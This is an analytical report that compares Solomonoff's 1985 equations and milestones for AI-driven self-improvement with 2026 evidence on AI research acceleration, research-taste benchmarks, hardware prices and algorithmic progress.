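Sandberg's survey gives the most accurate short account, although it misdates Vinge's term. Sandberg gives both equations, notes the importance of copying trained machines, and points out that the model covers one technical community, not technological growth in general. He sorts models of the singularity by type and puts Solomonoff's under accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress, but not under intelligence explosion. That seems right, because the equations count researchers and nothing in them becomes more intelligent. The "infinite progress" label fits the equations, but Solomonoff expected them to fail before progress became infinite, and Sandberg's summary omits that caveat.

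Sandberg also counts from when machines reach near-human ability, whereas Solomonoff counted from when ten thousand such machines cost $100 million. The two events could be years apart, but the simplification is reasonable in a one-paragraph summary.

The philosopher David Thorstad lists Solomonoff with Good and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a defender of the "singularity hypothesis", which he defines as a fundamental discontinuity in history, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. This is fair enough for a one-line citation. Solomonoff certainly forecast a discontinuity, but "defender" is generous because his five-page paper answers hardly any objections. The paper also makes people's fate depend more on how they use their machines than on the machines' own goals.

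The online copy of Solomonoff's paper has a more serious error in its headline, where the transcriber presents the range 2022 to 2076 as a forecast of "AGI", artificial general intelligence. Solomonoff did not use that term, and the range belongs to Milestone G. The transcriber's own notes put Milestone E, human-level AI in specific fields, at 2001 to 2055. Anyone who judges the forecast by the headline will therefore use dates that are 21 years too late.

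Solomonoff's equations give only how long it takes to reach the infinity point once the buying starts. The calendar date comes from his separate guesses about hardware prices, although later writers also commonly credit him with a formula for it.

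## How do the forecast's assumptions compare with AI in 2026?

By December 2026, AI had reached two of Solomonoff's milestones, D (reading English) and C (useful work on self-improvement). It had reached E (near-human problem solving) in mathematics, but not across all of a computer scientist's work. His estimate of the 2025 price of brain-sized hardware was about right, but only because two enormous errors cancelled out. His least accurate assumption was that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers.

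### Reading without a theory

Milestone D is the easiest to assess. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, can read almost any English and use it to solve problems. Solomonoff also wanted the machine to add what it reads to its memory, which a model does permanently only during training. Afterwards it works from the text it is given or from notes. Despite this minor difference, models had reached D by about 2023, slightly after the 1992 to 2020 range implied by his likelier dates for B.

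Solomonoff was right that the machine would have to learn English. But he expected a general theory of problem solving (B) to come first, and researchers still have no agreed theory and have found most of what works by trying it.

Solomonoff's own field, algorithmic probability, can claim some credit for the result. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the error score that developers reduce in the first stage of training as a measure of how well a model compresses text. In algorithmic probability, too, predicting a string well and finding a short description of it are nearly the same task. This connection still falls far short of the general theory he wanted.

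The missing theory makes the dates hard to check, because Solomonoff counted C and D from B. Counting back five to ten years from 2023 puts B between 2013 and 2018. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, dates from 2017, but it is a design, not a theory. If we can choose B afterwards, almost any outcome fits the forecast.

### Machines that work on themselves

C only requires a machine to do useful work on self-improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers increasingly use AI systems to build their successors. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

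METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how much difference this makes. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the underlying benchmark figure at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

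Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But C doesn't depend on the exact figure. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3, which would still be far more than Lenat got from Eurisko.

### Near which human?

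Milestone E is harder to judge, but the case that AI has reached it is strong in mathematics, the first field Solomonoff named for it. AI has settled questions of a size that most human mathematicians never settle. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported that month. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science from the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's blog.

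The equations, however, assume a machine that can replace a computer scientist, who does more than solve problems that somebody else has set. The models do well on such problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

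AI models can also choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems and had the same separate coding agent run them all, to keep coding skill out of the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores showed no such change of pace.

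AI models seem to be worse than experienced researchers at choosing research problems. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

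Shanshan Zhong and colleagues found a similar gap in *IdeaTaste* (2026). They gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the resulting proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the human communities in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. The test is biased, because a brilliant idea that no human had in 2026 would score badly.

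AI also looks less capable in ordinary work inside the companies than on benchmarks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with a benchmark-based extrapolation for September 2026, in which models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam considers the objection that some real requests may be impossible for anyone to carry out, but such requests would have to account for a very large gap.

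Whether E has been reached depends on which human Solomonoff meant. It has been reached if the machine only has to match a good mathematician on a stated problem, but not if ten thousand copies of it must be able to replace the people who advance computer science, as his next step requires. OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be closer to what the equations require. That date is five years after the end of his likelier range for E but well within his wider range, which runs to 2048.

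### Has anyone reached F or G?

Solomonoff described F in two ways, which give opposite answers about whether it has been reached. He called it a machine with the capacity of the computer science community, but also wrote that ten thousand copies of the E machine would have "a total computing capability close to that of the computer science community". Taken literally, the second description is about hardware. If a brain needs about 10^15 operations a second, ten thousand brains need about as much computing as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. xAI put 100,000 of them in one building in 2024. G, which he set at a hundred times the community's capacity, would need about a million chips, and Nvidia has sold several million.

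Measured by useful research, the best evidence on F comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which reports that Anthropic staff informally put their gain from internal models at about twelvefold. This doesn't mean that c is about 12 within the company, which would be well past F, where c is 2, because c adds people and machines together as if either could work alone. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and a twelvefold gain for a researcher is weak evidence of what the machines would produce without the researcher. There is no good evidence that anyone has reached F in this sense, let alone G.

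### Two errors that cancel

The cost of computing has fallen faster than the halving every four years that Solomonoff assumed. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. They found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years (*Trends in GPU price-performance*, 2022). Putting that rate into his equations at R = 0.1 shortens the time to infinity from 11 years to 8.

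Solomonoff's assumption about the brain was much less accurate. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, cost more than $10 million and peaked at about two billion operations a second, so his $10 million would have bought roughly a billion. Hans Moravec estimated in 1998 that matching the brain takes about 10^14 operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) surveys several estimation methods and concludes that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. By Carlsmith's figure, Solomonoff's machine was about a million times too slow.

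An H100 performs close to 10^15 operations a second and cost about $30,000 in 2025. The right-hand column below was calculated from these figures for this report.

| | Solomonoff | With later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized hardware in 1985 | $10 million | about $10 trillion |
| Fall in price, 1985 to 2025 | about 1,000-fold | about 300 million-fold |
| Brain-sized hardware in 2025 | $10,000 | about $30,000 |

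The errors cancel to within a factor of three, and inflation accounts for the remaining difference, since $10,000 in 1985 was worth about $30,000 in 2025. The close match is partly luck, because Carlsmith considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible, which would put the 2025 price between $300 and $3 million. The comparison also favors modern chips, because the Cray's operations used 64-bit numbers, while the H100's use 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for most AI. The price also covers only the chip, not the rest of the computer.

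### What the price of computing leaves out

x, the computing power that a dollar buys, counts only hardware. A better program that does the same work on half the chips is worth as much to a buyer as a halving of chip prices, but it doesn't appear anywhere in the equations. This turns out to be a large omission. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although computing remains perhaps the most important resource for research. Epoch AI's September 2026 article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about thirteenfold a year, which is a halving every three months or so.

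If x fell in price at that rate with c at 1, the equations would reach infinity in about 19 months at R = 0.1. This figure shouldn't be treated as a forecast, because the thirteenfold fall came from a fast-growing field with fast-growing budgets, whereas Solomonoff's starting rate is for a community of constant size. The fall was also in the price of a benchmark score, which is not the same as the price of a scientist's work.

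Developers can also install a better program on every chip they already own, whereas cheaper hardware helps only with future purchases. The feedback from better software would therefore act on the whole artificial community at once, much as in Yudkowsky's series, and would be stronger than in Solomonoff's equations.

### Do twice as many researchers make twice the progress?

Evidence from chips is fairly favorable to Solomonoff's assumption that a community of constant size keeps halving costs forever. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip was only slightly harder than the last. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, but the number of transistors grew several millionfold over that period. They put β, the exponent for how much harder ideas become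 to find, at 0.2 for Moore's law. With this β, λ at 1 and R at 0.1, the community takes 14.0 years to grow a hundredfold instead of 10.9, and the infinity point comes after 14.6 years instead of 11.0.

For AI software, economists usually estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. An explosion requires r to be above 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson thought the evidence leaned towards a value above 1. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, which allows for either an explosion or progress that fizzles out.

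Even if r is above 1, the speed also depends on λ alone, and Solomonoff's proportional rule looks weakest here. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. Because progress also comes from bigger training runs, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, which is fourfold to ninefold. Since the easier ideas are found first, Cotra thinks the gain in labour needed by now may be about tenfold.

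The squaring comes from an assumed formula, so the result is not a measurement, though it fits the twelvefold gain that staff report. If doubling progress takes between four and nine times the labour, λ is between 0.5 and about 0.3. A community 100 times as large would then work between 10 and about 4 times as fast, and Solomonoff's century of inventions would take between 10 and 23 years rather than one.

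Even in this favourable case, Cotra compares the gain to giving a researcher ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, rather than to adding a team of ten. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. Solomonoff's afterthought about one large mind fits this evidence better than his equations do.

### One per cent of the money

The 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total about $740 billion, based on figures Fortune gave in October. Suppose 1 per cent of that, $7.4 billion a year, bought AI researchers at Solomonoff's 2025 price of $100 million for ten thousand. By this report's calculation, R would be 74, the community would double in five days, and the equations would reach infinity in about seven months.

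The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so the money was already available, but the predicted acceleration has not happened. The price of machines is not the main reason. At $30,000 a machine instead of $10,000, R would still be about 25 and the infinity point would arrive in about a year. If instead the relevant human community is now ten times as large as Solomonoff's ten thousand, R falls to 7.4 and the wait rises to 22 months, which is still implausibly soon.

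One explanation is that E has not arrived in the form Solomonoff's equations require. In 2025, anyone with $30,000 could buy a chip with about the computing power of a brain, but nobody could buy a machine able to do the work of a creative computer scientist, so the period his equations describe has not begun. If this is right, the equations could still hold, but the 2036 date is too early.

Lower returns to extra researchers explain some of the rest. With λ between 0.5 and 0.3, the same budget takes about two and a half to six years to reach infinity, even if ideas never get harder to find.

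Growth in this example also depends less on the feedback loop than it did in Solomonoff's forecast. With R at 74, c reaches 100 in six months, but it would get there in 16 months even if computing never became cheaper, because the budget alone buys 74 communities a year. Solomonoff assumed $10 million a year, which was so little that most of the growth had to come from falling prices.

The last days of the run illustrate Hall's objection about chip-making equipment. Four days before the infinity, when c reaches 1,000, the same $7.4 billion buys brain-sized machines at a rate of about 870 million a year.
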